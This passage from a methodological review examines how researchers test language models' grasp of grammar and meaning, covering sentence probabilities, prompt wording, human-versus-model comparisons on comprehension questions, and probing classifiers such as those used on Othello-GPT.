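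A cut-off on raw probability can't separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings, even in principle. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. Likewise, only finitely many strings can reach any other cut-off above zero. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences fall below the cut-off. Infinitely many are also less probable than any given ungrammatical string to which the model gives some probability.

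Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English tests, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence of a minimal pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences and ignored the pairs, the scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, even after adjustment for length or word frequency. The chance that a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one (the AUC) never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

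The models still preferred the ungrammatical sentence in about one pair in five. Some of those pairs may have been badly matched in meaning, but in others the models may not have learned the rule.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raise a different problem. If a test contains only grammatical errors, any sensitivity to oddness will look like sensitivity to grammar. They therefore compared several kinds of oddness, using 50 sets of sentences like this one:

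| Type of sentence | John was craving a glass of … |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | cold water |
| Less common | cold beer |
| Ungrammatical | water cold |
| Odd but possible | cold tears |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops |

All eight models tested, including some with 32 billion parameters, gave the ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities than the less common ones. In seven of the models, the ungrammatical sentences didn't differ significantly from the odd but possible ones, such as "cold tears". The eighth, a DeepSeek model, gave the odd but possible sentences lower probabilities than the ungrammatical ones. Every model gave the lowest probabilities to sentences like the one about cold laptops.

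A low probability therefore doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence, or whether anything is. This limit follows from Hu and colleagues' equation, since "cold laptops" changes the message as well as the words. The result doesn't show that the models treat the two kinds of oddness alike internally, because very different causes can lower a probability by the same amount. It also doesn't undermine a comparison between "cold water" and "water cold", where the message stays nearly the same.

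The laptop sentence is also evidence about meaning, because sensitivity to word order alone would not explain why the models reacted to it most strongly. Leivada and colleagues think the models react only because such phrases match their training text poorly, without understanding what is wrong, and their experiment can't rule this out. But tests of semantic understanding are partly meant to detect sensitivity to what is possible, and the models showed it on a measurement that requires no judgement about language.

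### Computation before an answer

Measuring a model's probabilities removes the demands of answering a question, but it doesn't give the model more time to work. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued, in a passage that Hu and Levy quote, that "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model. People recover from a misread sentence when they have longer to think, but a model computes the same distribution every time from the same text. He concludes that its failures are failures of competence.

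This is true of a single prediction from an ordinary transformer, but not of Huginn, a model that Geiping and colleagues built. Huginn switched from "jars" to "glow sticks" when it had more internal steps to process the same sentence.

Hu and Levy suggest that the natural place to look for a language model's competence, if it has any, is in the probabilities it assigns to strings rather than in its replies to prompts. Huginn complicates this because its probabilities depended on how many steps of computation it ran. Anyone testing such a model should therefore vary the number of steps before concluding that it can't do something.

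Ordinary transformers can get extra computation by writing out intermediate steps. Prompts that allow only "1" or "2" as a reply prevent this, and so does measuring probabilities directly, right after the question. Direct measurement makes the fewest linguistic demands, but it can still underestimate a model trained to reason in writing.

### When a change of wording seems to help

Small changes in wording can matter even when nobody asks the model for a judgement. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open models 192 short stories based on the test with Maxi's chocolate. In half of them the main character, like Maxi, is away when someone moves an object and so has a false belief about where it is, while in the other half the character sees the move. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "X thinks the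 book is in the" or "X goes to get the book from the". The model's answer is the place to which it gives the higher probability.

With "thinks", models did much better on the stories about false beliefs. But the control stories, in which the character watches, give reason to doubt that "goes to get" had been hiding their ability. The figures below, converted from Kouwenhoven and colleagues' accuracy scores, show how often each of the four sizes of OLMo 2 chose the original place before any chat training. A perfect model would choose it 100% of the time when the character was away and 0% when the character watched.

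| Model | "Goes to get", away | "Goes to get", watching | "Thinks", away | "Thinks", watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

Asking what the character "thinks" instead of where the character "goes to get" the object raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on false beliefs from 54% to 94%. But with "thinks", the model also chose the original place 81% of the time when the character had seen the object move. The difference between the two kinds of story was 13 percentage points, down from 44 with "goes to get", so the model's answers depended less on what the character saw. The 7-billion-parameter model is a better example of real improvement, because the same difference grew from 4 points to 25.

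Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the effect to how people use "think". Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", so "Alex thinks that Bo went" suggests that Bo may not have gone. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 open models, reports that "think" biases people in the same direction. The models have therefore learned how people use "think", and this interferes with testing whether they can follow the story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude only that the models' reasoning about false beliefs isn't robust, not that it is absent.

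They also found that models trained to reason did worse than the others on false beliefs with "goes to get". But the scoring compared the two places before these models could write out any reasoning.

One rescue from 2022 had no such control. GPT-3 would often answer nonsensical questions as if they made sense, which critics took as a sign that it didn't understand them. Rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, then tried a prompt that told the model to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 could often tell nonsense from sensible questions, so it seemed to have had the ability all along.

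The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To test this, he asked it questions that were strange but meaningful. He also added a third option, "I don't know", because a person might say "yo be real" to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer.

Davis asked GPT-3 whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions have answers, but GPT-3 rejected them with "yo be real." When he repeated some of his questions using rictic's exact prompt, the model still rejected the ones it had rejected before.

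In Davis's test, GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at sorting the questions into his three groups, though he had too few questions to be sure. It rejected a question about the name of the Prophet Amos's pet lobster, and said it didn't know the name of Amos's mother. But it also said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

A success with a new prompt needs controls as much as a failure does. The critics' questions couldn't show whether GPT-3 was unable to recognise nonsense or just hadn't been told that it could object. The new prompt gave it that option, but testing whether it recognises nonsense or rejects anything unfamiliar also requires questions that are just as unusual but make sense. It also helps to check the answers the model does give. When Davis asked, GPT-3 correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, but then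 wrongly gave the same answer for April 7.

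## Comparing models with people on simple sentences

Testers can ask a model about the events a sentence describes instead of asking it to judge the sentence. Dentella, Günther and colleagues did this in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024) because other researchers had objected to metalinguistic prompts. One of their texts reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, to which the correct answer is yes.

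Dentella and colleagues tested seven models on 40 questions like this. The models did much worse than people, so the team concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language". Another team gave the same questions to new participants and newer models, and concluded that some models do better than people.

### The original test

Each text describes three or five named people, using common verbs and no pronouns or negation. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions and no for the rest, so guessing would score 50% on average. Each model answered every question six times, three times at any length and three times when told to use just one word, which gave 1,680 replies. Dentella and colleagues also tested 400 people, who each answered 20 of the questions three times in one of the two formats, for 24,000 replies.

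People got about 90% right, GPT-4 got 83%, and Falcon 180B and Llama 2 70B got 66% each. The other four models (GPT-3.5, Mixtral, Bard and Gemini) didn't beat chance, and Bard scored significantly below it. The seven models' combined score didn't differ significantly from chance.

Dentella and colleagues also measured stability, counting a model's answers to a question as stable if all three replies in a format agreed. Bard's answers were stable 66% of the time, Gemini's 80% and Falcon's 83%, while people almost never changed their answers. Gemini's stable answers were often wrong.

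Dentella and colleagues also thought the models' mistakes looked unlike human ones. Given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini did not determine whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because it lacked information about what John was reading. They add that anyone who credits a model with knowing grammar because it writes correct sentences should also count its failures. They suggest that the models lack an operation for combining grammar and meaning. *Your favorite virtual assistant responds to you* (2025), from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, concludes more broadly that intelligence and reasoning "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference".

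The demand for equal treatment is reasonable, but Dentella and colleagues' comparison of the best model with the best people is less convincing. They point out that 51 people made no mistakes, while GPT-4 made some. But the other 349 people, 87% of the sample, made mistakes too. Each person also gave only 60 replies, compared with GPT-4's 240, and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Testing people again

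In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done well by looking back at the text after reading the question. They gave the questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and question together, and the other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds a result for GPT-5.

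| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | About 90% |
| New participants, text still visible | 85.2% |
| New participants, text gone | 73.0% |
| Falcon 180B, one-word answers | 76% |
| GPT-4, one-word answers | 81% |
| o1-mini | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |

The new participants did worse than the original ones even when they could reread. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they say Dentella and colleagues included in the original scores. Dentella and colleagues report in their methods that they left these checks out. Including them would have made little difference anyway, because they made up only 5% of the trials. Removing them would lower a score of 90% to 89.5%, still well above the new participants' 85.2%.

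Repetition may explain more of the gap. The original participants answered each question three times, and the new ones only once. In their 2023 study of grammaticality, Dentella and colleagues found that people who first answered wrongly tended to correct themselves when the same sentence came up again.

### Is it fair to forbid rereading?

Goldberg and colleagues think the version without rereading is closer to ordinary comprehension, because people usually reread a text only when they have failed to understand it. But a language model still has access to the whole text when it reaches the question, as Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the 73% seem an unfairly low standard for comparison.

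Neither version matches what a model does. In the transformers behind these chat models, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a question that comes after the text can't change the activations already computed for the text. The model can use those stored activations to answer, but it can't go back over the text with the question in mind, as a person does when rereading. A reasoning model can get closer to rereading by writing out the relevant parts of the text after the question.

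GPT-4 therefore does better or worse than people depending on the version chosen. Falcon's lead over people who couldn't reread is too small to mean much, because each model gave 120 one-word replies and three percentage points is about four replies.

The new human scores are more useful as an estimate of how often a capable reader fails. People who understand English got 14.8% of the questions wrong when they could reread the text and 27% wrong when they couldn't, while guessing gets 50% wrong. A wrong answer is therefore 3.4 times as likely from guessing as from a person who can reread, but only 1.9 times as likely as from a person who can't.

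Over 40 independent questions, though, a score of exactly 20 is more than 100 times as likely from a guesser as from a reader who gets each question right 73% of the time. So human fallibility alone doesn't explain a chance-level score like Mixtral's. To defend Mixtral, someone would need to find a cause that affected many questions at once, such as the scoring or the way the researchers ran the test.

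### What counted as a correct answer

None of the texts contains a negation, so none strictly implies that something didn't happen. To answer no, a reader has to assume that the text mentions every relevant event. For example, one text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is no, but the text doesn't rule out that Donna kissed her back.

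Goldberg and colleagues point out that 40% of the questions concern actions that people often return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. People made more errors on these questions in the original study and in both versions of the new one. Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models, did too. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from inferring, as people do, that the action was returned.

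Two coders working with Goldberg and colleagues judged that the original team had scored 25% of the longer replies wrongly or too harshly. In one clear mistake, the original team marked Falcon's reply wrong even though it correctly said that Molly had laughed at Andrew.

Other cases are less clear. When asked whether anyone had kissed Mary, Llama 2 gave the expected answer, no, but its explanation called her "the recipient of the kisses". Goldberg and colleagues list this among the replies that should have been marked correct. But the explanation contradicts the answer, which supports Dentella and colleagues' complaint that the models' explanations make little sense.

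For the journal version, Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to judge the 840 longer replies, with at least five judges per reply. The researchers overturned a score when at least 80% of the reply's judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 replies from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points for the models.

This method is noisy with only five judges per reply. Five people guessing at random would overturn 19% of the scores, and the real judges overturned 29%. The judges didn't reach 80% agreement either way on about 38% of the replies. Still, they corrected far more scores in the models' favour than against them, so the original scoring was probably too harsh. But the judges may also have been too easily impressed by a confident explanation.

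Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 2 assigned to two versions of each text, one followed by the correct answer and one followed by the wrong answer. This method doesn't require anyone to interpret a long reply. Llama 2 gave the correct version the higher probability on all 40 questions, whereas a bias towards yes or no would have got only 20 right.

The two strings in each comparison differ only in the final yes or no, so the comparison shows which answer the model gives the higher probability. Llama 2 would have got a perfect score if it had always picked the more probable answer, but its actual replies were right only 66% of the time. The errors probably came from random sampling, drifting into long explanations, or differences in how the two teams set up the prompts. This comparison is the strongest part of the reanalysis because it shows that the information needed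 for the correct answers was available to one of the models that had done badly.

### Do changing answers show a lack of understanding?

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by sampling, and gives its preferred answer with probability p each time. The probability that three independent replies agree is

p³ + (1 − p)³

A model that chooses between two answers at random would have a stability of 25%. A model that gives one answer 87% of the time would have a stability of 66%, the same as Bard's. Halving that model's temperature would raise its stability to 94%, and setting the temperature to zero would raise it to 100%. The network would be the same in each case, so stability depends partly on a setting unrelated to what the model has learned.

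Rakshit and colleagues don't think it is useful to compare how stable people's and models' answers are. They infer from the replies that the models had access to earlier questions in the conversation. A model that is given the same question again may treat the repetition as a hint that its first answer was wrong. People in an online experiment are less likely to do so, because they can tell that the questions come from a program.

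A follow-up by some of the original researchers weakens the case further. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) translated the 40 questions into 11 other languages and tested three models. Grok-3's answers were more stable than people's in nine of the 12 languages, and DeepSeek-V3's were in seven. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 got only 51% right, against 98% for people, but its answers were more stable than theirs.

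Inconsistent answers still matter to someone who relies on a model, and they can be a sign that yes and no are about equally probable. If people find a question easy and a model is split 50:50 on it, the split is some evidence that the model hasn't worked out the answer. But three replies are a poor way to measure the split. Many replies in fresh conversations, or the probabilities themselves, would give a better estimate.

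### What the perfect scores change

GPT-5 and o1-mini got perfect scores, which shows that language models can do this task. The failures of seven older models therefore don't support the claim that the method of language modelling rules out understanding. But the newer scores don't show that GPT-3.5 or Bard could have done the task.

The newer models may have seen the questions, which were available online. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new versions of some grammar sentences to avoid this problem, but they reused the original comprehension questions. Moskvina and colleagues' results make it less likely that exposure explains the perfect scores, because GPT-4o got 82% in English, almost the same as the older GPT-4's 81%. Unlike those two models, o1-mini and GPT-5 can reason before they answer.

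A critic could argue that reasoning models get perfect scores by solving the questions as logic puzzles, without understanding them. If so, the test is a poor measure of understanding, and low scores on it are also weaker evidence that a model lacks understanding.

Moskvina and colleagues don't respond to the reanalysis. They conclude that even top models fall short of people, though they tested neither o1-mini nor GPT-5. The scores below show how much the result depends on the language.

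| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

GPT-4o did about as well as people in Spanish, so it can evidently work out who did what to whom. Its low score in Japanese therefore comes from how it handles Japanese or from the translated questions. A researcher who tested it only in Japanese might have concluded that it lacked the ability altogether.

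Members of the group have since made a different claim about what models lack. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models and 313 people questions about sentences with "if". In one question, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and nobody mows it. People tend to infer that Paul didn't get the money, though he could have earned it some other way. Some models followed strict logic, and others interpreted every kind of "if" sentence the same way.

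In their 2026 study, Morosi and colleagues call the models "accurate semantic operators" that miss what speakers imply. Missing an implication is a narrower problem than being unable to tell who deceived whom. Their description is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's suggestion that its models "do not really understand the meaning of words", although most of the models in the 2026 study are newer.

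### Nested clauses and practice

An earlier comparison used sentences with one clause nested inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the correct and incorrect verb forms.

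The models made few errors on the inner verb when the sentence had no phrase like "near the cabinet". With such a three-word phrase added, they fell below chance on that verb when the first and third nouns were plural and the second was singular. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", for example, they preferred "hold" to "holds", apparently because the plural nouns interfered with agreement with "man". They stayed above chance on the outer verb.

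The title's "unlike humans" is based on an earlier experiment, in which people also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance. That experiment used Italian sentences, while the GPT-2 models were tested on English ones. Only the people had received training in the task.

In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen (2024) gave models examples to match the training that people had received, and the human advantage disappeared. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the training may have taught people something too. Once both have had practice, the comparison no longer supports the conclusion that people can handle nesting and language models can't.

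### Sentences that mislead people

People can also do badly on a short sentence made of easy words. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence, which readers misinterpret at first. They think the man hunted the deer, until they reach "ran" and have to reconsider.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested people and models on sentences that are easy to misread, using questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" They counted "no" as correct. They also reordered each sentence to prevent the misreading, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". People scored 37.0% on these questions overall, but 95.4% on simple ones such as whether the deer ran into the woods. The best model, o1-preview, scored 78%.

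The breakdown below suggests that many of the human errors had a cause other than a failure to understand English. If a model had scored 37% where guessing gets 50%, some researchers would probably have taken the score as proof that it didn't understand English.

| Sentence | Order | People | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man hunted, the deer ran | Garden path | 13% | 15% |
| The man hunted, the deer ran | Reordered | 20% | 22% |
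| The man hunted, the child ran | Garden path | 48% | 36% |
| The man hunted, the child ran | Reordered | 56% | 55% |
| The boy washed, the dog barked | Garden path | 30% | 20% |
| The boy washed, the dog barked | Reordered | 64% | 46% |

Each row covers a set of similar sentences. Even with the trap removed, people answered "no" only 20% of the time in the deer set. The rest of the time, they were probably making a sensible guess about what the man was hunting. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", but participants had to answer yes or no.

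The washing sentences are a better test of misreading, because "the boy washed" means he washed himself. On these sentences, the garden-path order lowered people's score by 33 percentage points and Gemma's by 26.

The models also made this mistake in tasks without yes-or-no questions. Amouyal and colleagues had them split each sentence into two, such as "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models correctly split more than 90% of the reordered sentences, but all did worse on garden-path sentences. DALL-E 3, an image generator, made the same mistake when it drew the boy washing the dog. Since the misreading showed up in several tasks, the wording of the question can't be its only cause.

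People and models can get similar scores for different reasons, though. People saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and had five seconds to answer a single question. The models received the whole sentence and some worked examples. Amouyal and colleagues found it surprising that models struggled without these time limits. But a transformer that reads left to right computes its activations for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", so it may have its own difficulty abandoning a first interpretation.

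### What a fair comparison must match

Models and people should get equivalent instructions and practice, and the same access to the text. Researchers should test people with and without rereading, and models with and without written reasoning. If the ranking changes between versions, as it did for GPT-4, they should report the change instead of treating one version as the true comparison.

People and models should both be able to answer that the text doesn't give enough information, and the scorers shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each reply. Researchers should ask each question in a new conversation.

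Researchers also have to decide which people and which models to compare. Morosi and colleagues excluded 51 of their 364 participants, including anyone who got more than three of nine filler questions wrong. They applied no similar rule to their 25 models, which ranged from GPT-5 to DistilBERT, a small question-answering system. The average score of such a mixed group is a poor guide to how any one model performs. Showing where each model falls within the range of individual people's scores is more informative.

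A claim that models do worse than people needs data on how people answer, and experts' judgments of what is correct can't replace that data. Dentella and colleagues introduced their study with sentences that GPT-3 had misjudged, including "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which linguists consider grammatical. When Goldberg and colleagues asked people to rate that sentence from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning fully grammatical, the average rating was 2.1. People disagreed with the experts on six of the seven sentences tested.

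## When a simple classifier finds nothing in the model's activations

A model that gives the wrong answer about who deceived whom may still have worked out the right one, as Llama 2's probabilities showed. Researchers can also check the model's activations, from which the probabilities are computed, by training a diagnostic classifier to predict the correct answer from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, quotes early papers in which researchers found that a classifier did no better than guessing and took this as evidence that the information wasn't there. In one of them, Hupkes and colleagues wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state", meaning the activations. Adi and colleagues also allowed that the information might be there but not in a useful form.

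### From activations to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled sentences and records the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. In a model that reads left to right, only that token's activations can reflect the whole sentence. This gives one list of d numbers per sentence, h₁ to h_d.

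A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

If the score is above zero, the classifier predicts "grammatical". Logistic regression, a common version, also converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). With activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.4, the score is 0.6 and the probability is about 0.65. With three or more labels, the classifier computes a separate weighted sum for each and applies softmax.

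Training finds the weights and the constant that best fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then scores the classifier on sentences held out of training, because a classifier with thousands of weights could do well on the training sentences just by fitting their accidental patterns.

### What a simple classifier can miss

Researchers keep the classifier simple because a large neural network trained on the activations might learn grammar from the labels, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. Hewitt and Liang tested for a related problem, memorisation, by giving words random labels that a classifier could learn only by memorising them. They subtracted the score on this control task from the score on the real one. According to Belinkov, the difference tends to be larger for linear classifiers than for more complex ones.

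Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that researchers should use the most powerful classifier they can if they want to estimate how much information the activations contain. But this makes it very easy for a property to count as present. Early activations still contain most of the information about which words the model received, so a powerful enough classifier could compute almost anything that follows from the text.

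A simple classifier can also miss information that is present, as Lee and Kondor (2026) show with an artificial example in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They took two values, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and mixed them into lists of 64 numbers. The task was to predict from each list whether a and b were equal. A linear classifier got 50.1% right, which is about chance. A quadratic classifier, which can also use products of two numbers in the list, got 100%.

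No choice of weights lets the linear classifier separate pairs (a, b) with equal values from pairs with unequal values, where a and b are each 1 or −1. Its score has the form ua + vb + c, where u, v and c are constants. The score must be positive for the equal pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding those two scores gives 2c, so c must be positive. The score must also be negative for the unequal pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Those scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative, which is a contradiction. The product ab does separate the pairs, since it is 1 for equal values and −1 for unequal ones.

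A linear classifier could have read either a or b, but it found nothing when tested on whether they were equal. So a null result from a linear classifier shows that a property isn't linearly readable at that layer and token. The model may still be able to use it, because the later layers of a transformer aren't limited to weighted sums.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known reversal of such a result involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

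To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on its activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear classifiers did only slightly better than linear classifiers trained on a network with random weights. Small neural networks did far better as classifiers, so Li and colleagues concluded that the activations encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

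In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the current player's discs and the opponent's. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Study | Classifier | Labels | Network | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
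| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Random weights | 26.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Random weights | 25.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Trained | 0.4% |

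The linear classifiers, with an error rate of 20% to 25%, had learned which squares had discs on them but almost nothing about the discs' colours. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, because 47% of the squares were occupied. A classifier that knew which squares were occupied and guessed the colours would be wrong on half of those, or 23.5% of all squares.

The reason is the same as in the example with a and b. A disc is black if it is mine and black is playing, or if it is yours and white is playing. To work out its colour, you have to check whether two things match, which a weighted sum can't do. Ownership needs no such check, because the network apparently stores it directly.

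Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They added the classifier's "mine" direction to the activations so that the network would treat an opponent's disc as the current player's own. Checked against the altered board, its predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left alone. They needed this test because activations can carry information that the model doesn't use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, although someone navigating by the map uses only what it shows about the streets.

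Late in the game, the network often had the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler methods for nearly full boards. A classifier can therefore find nothing at one layer even when the network is about to answer correctly.

People describe an Othello board by colour, so black and white were the obvious labels to try. The labels to use for the meaning of a sentence are much less obvious. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the property and dataset. A claim that a property is missing needs the same details. The survey also lists properties that models don't store along a single direction. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week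 in a circle. A single direction can't capture this circular order, because Sunday is next to Monday.

### Changing the coordinates

A null result could also depend on how a model happens to store its information. Suppose one model stores a and b as two separate activations, while another stores a + b and a − b. Both contain the same information, and a linear classifier can read a from either, since in the second model a is half the sum of the two activations. A classifier limited to one activation could read a from the first model but not from the second.

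Lee and Kondor show that this kind of difference is unavoidable in the final layer, where a model turns its activations into a score for each token by taking weighted sums. If two models always give the same scores, then under fairly standard conditions their final activations are related by

h′ = Ah + c

where A is a matrix that can be inverted and c is a fixed list of numbers. This is called an affine change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of classifiers should survive any such change, so that whatever score it can produce from h, it can also produce from h′.

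They then prove that very few simple families stay the same under every affine change. If a family of continuous scoring functions has this property, is closed under addition and scaling, and has a limited number of adjustable parameters, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Apart from constants, the simplest such family is the linear classifiers, which have degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs, degree 3 adds products of three, and so on.

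When a family of formulas allows only a few terms, its predictions depend on the choice of coordinates. In one experiment, Lee and Kondor moved a full quadratic formula to new coordinates, and its predictions stayed the same to within about a hundred-billionth. In the new coordinates, a version restricted to 50 terms chosen in the old ones did much worse than always predicting the average.

If no linear classifier can read a property from one model's final layer, none can read it from an equivalent model's final layer either, so the failure doesn't result from the particular coordinates one model uses. But a degree-2 classifier might still succeed. The proof covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor expect that earlier layers may follow different rules.

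They measured how much a degree-2 classifier can add over a linear one on the grammatical task of telling whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear classifiers on features of individual words and applied them to the subject and the verb. They then combined the 60 scores in different ways, including a linear combination and a restricted degree-2 classifier, which multiplies two weighted sums. The results below are AUCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

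| Model | Linear | Restricted degree 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

Agreement is a matching problem, like equality between a and b, so Lee and Kondor expected a degree-2 classifier to help. But more flexibility didn't always help. A full quadratic classifier scored only 0.819 to 0.872 because it fitted its training examples almost perfectly and did worse on new ones.

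The degree-2 classifier's gain doesn't show that Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from other sentences to prevent the classifier from using unrelated cues, so the model had never processed the two words together. Its activations encoded whether each word was singular or plural, and the classifier compared them. A linear classifier can therefore miss a relation even when both of its parts are readable from the activations. When a degree-2 classifier finds the relation, the model may not have computed it.

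### When too few texts carry the signal

In Othello-GPT, the classifier succeeded once the labels were better chosen. The sample of texts can also cause a classifier to fail. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model's activations encode gender. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", a linear classifier has an AUC of 1. For the same model, the AUC falls to 0.70 on a realistic collection in which seven out of ten sentences mention no such attribute. On a hundred sentences with even fewer such mentions, it is 0.55, which could easily be luck.

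Hai and Li work out how large a share of the texts must carry the signal before an audit can be expected to detect it. When the signal is weak, the smallest such share is about

α* = 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

- α* is the share of texts that must carry the signal, from 0 to 1.
- n is the number of held-out texts, split about evenly between the two labels.
- s is the distance between the two groups' average activations, measured in units of the spread within each group. If every text carries the signal, s = 1 allows an AUC of at most 0.76, and s = 4 allows more than 0.99.
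- z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk it is 1.645, because 5% of a standard normal curve lies above that point.
- z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a signal that is really there. For 80% power it is 0.84.

The 2.05 in the formula is 2√π/√3, rounded, and comes from comparing the signal with the noise. Without a signal, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), or 0.058 for 100 texts. A weak signal in a share α of the texts raises the best possible AUC by about αs/(2√π). For the test to have the desired power, this rise must be at least z₁ + z₂ standard deviations. Solving for α gives the formula.

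With s = 1, n = 100, a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power,

α* = 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.84) / (1 × 10) ≈ 0.51

About half the texts must carry the signal. The auditor needs about 290 texts if only 30% carry it, and about 2,600 if only 10% do. When the share falls below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend calling the audit "underpowered" rather than calling the model "unbiased".

Calling such a null result uninformative goes slightly too far, because power falls gradually. With 100 texts and a share of 30%, the best classifier would still detect the signal roughly 40% of the time. A null result would be about 1.6 times as likely if the signal were absent as if it were present, which is weak evidence that the signal is absent.

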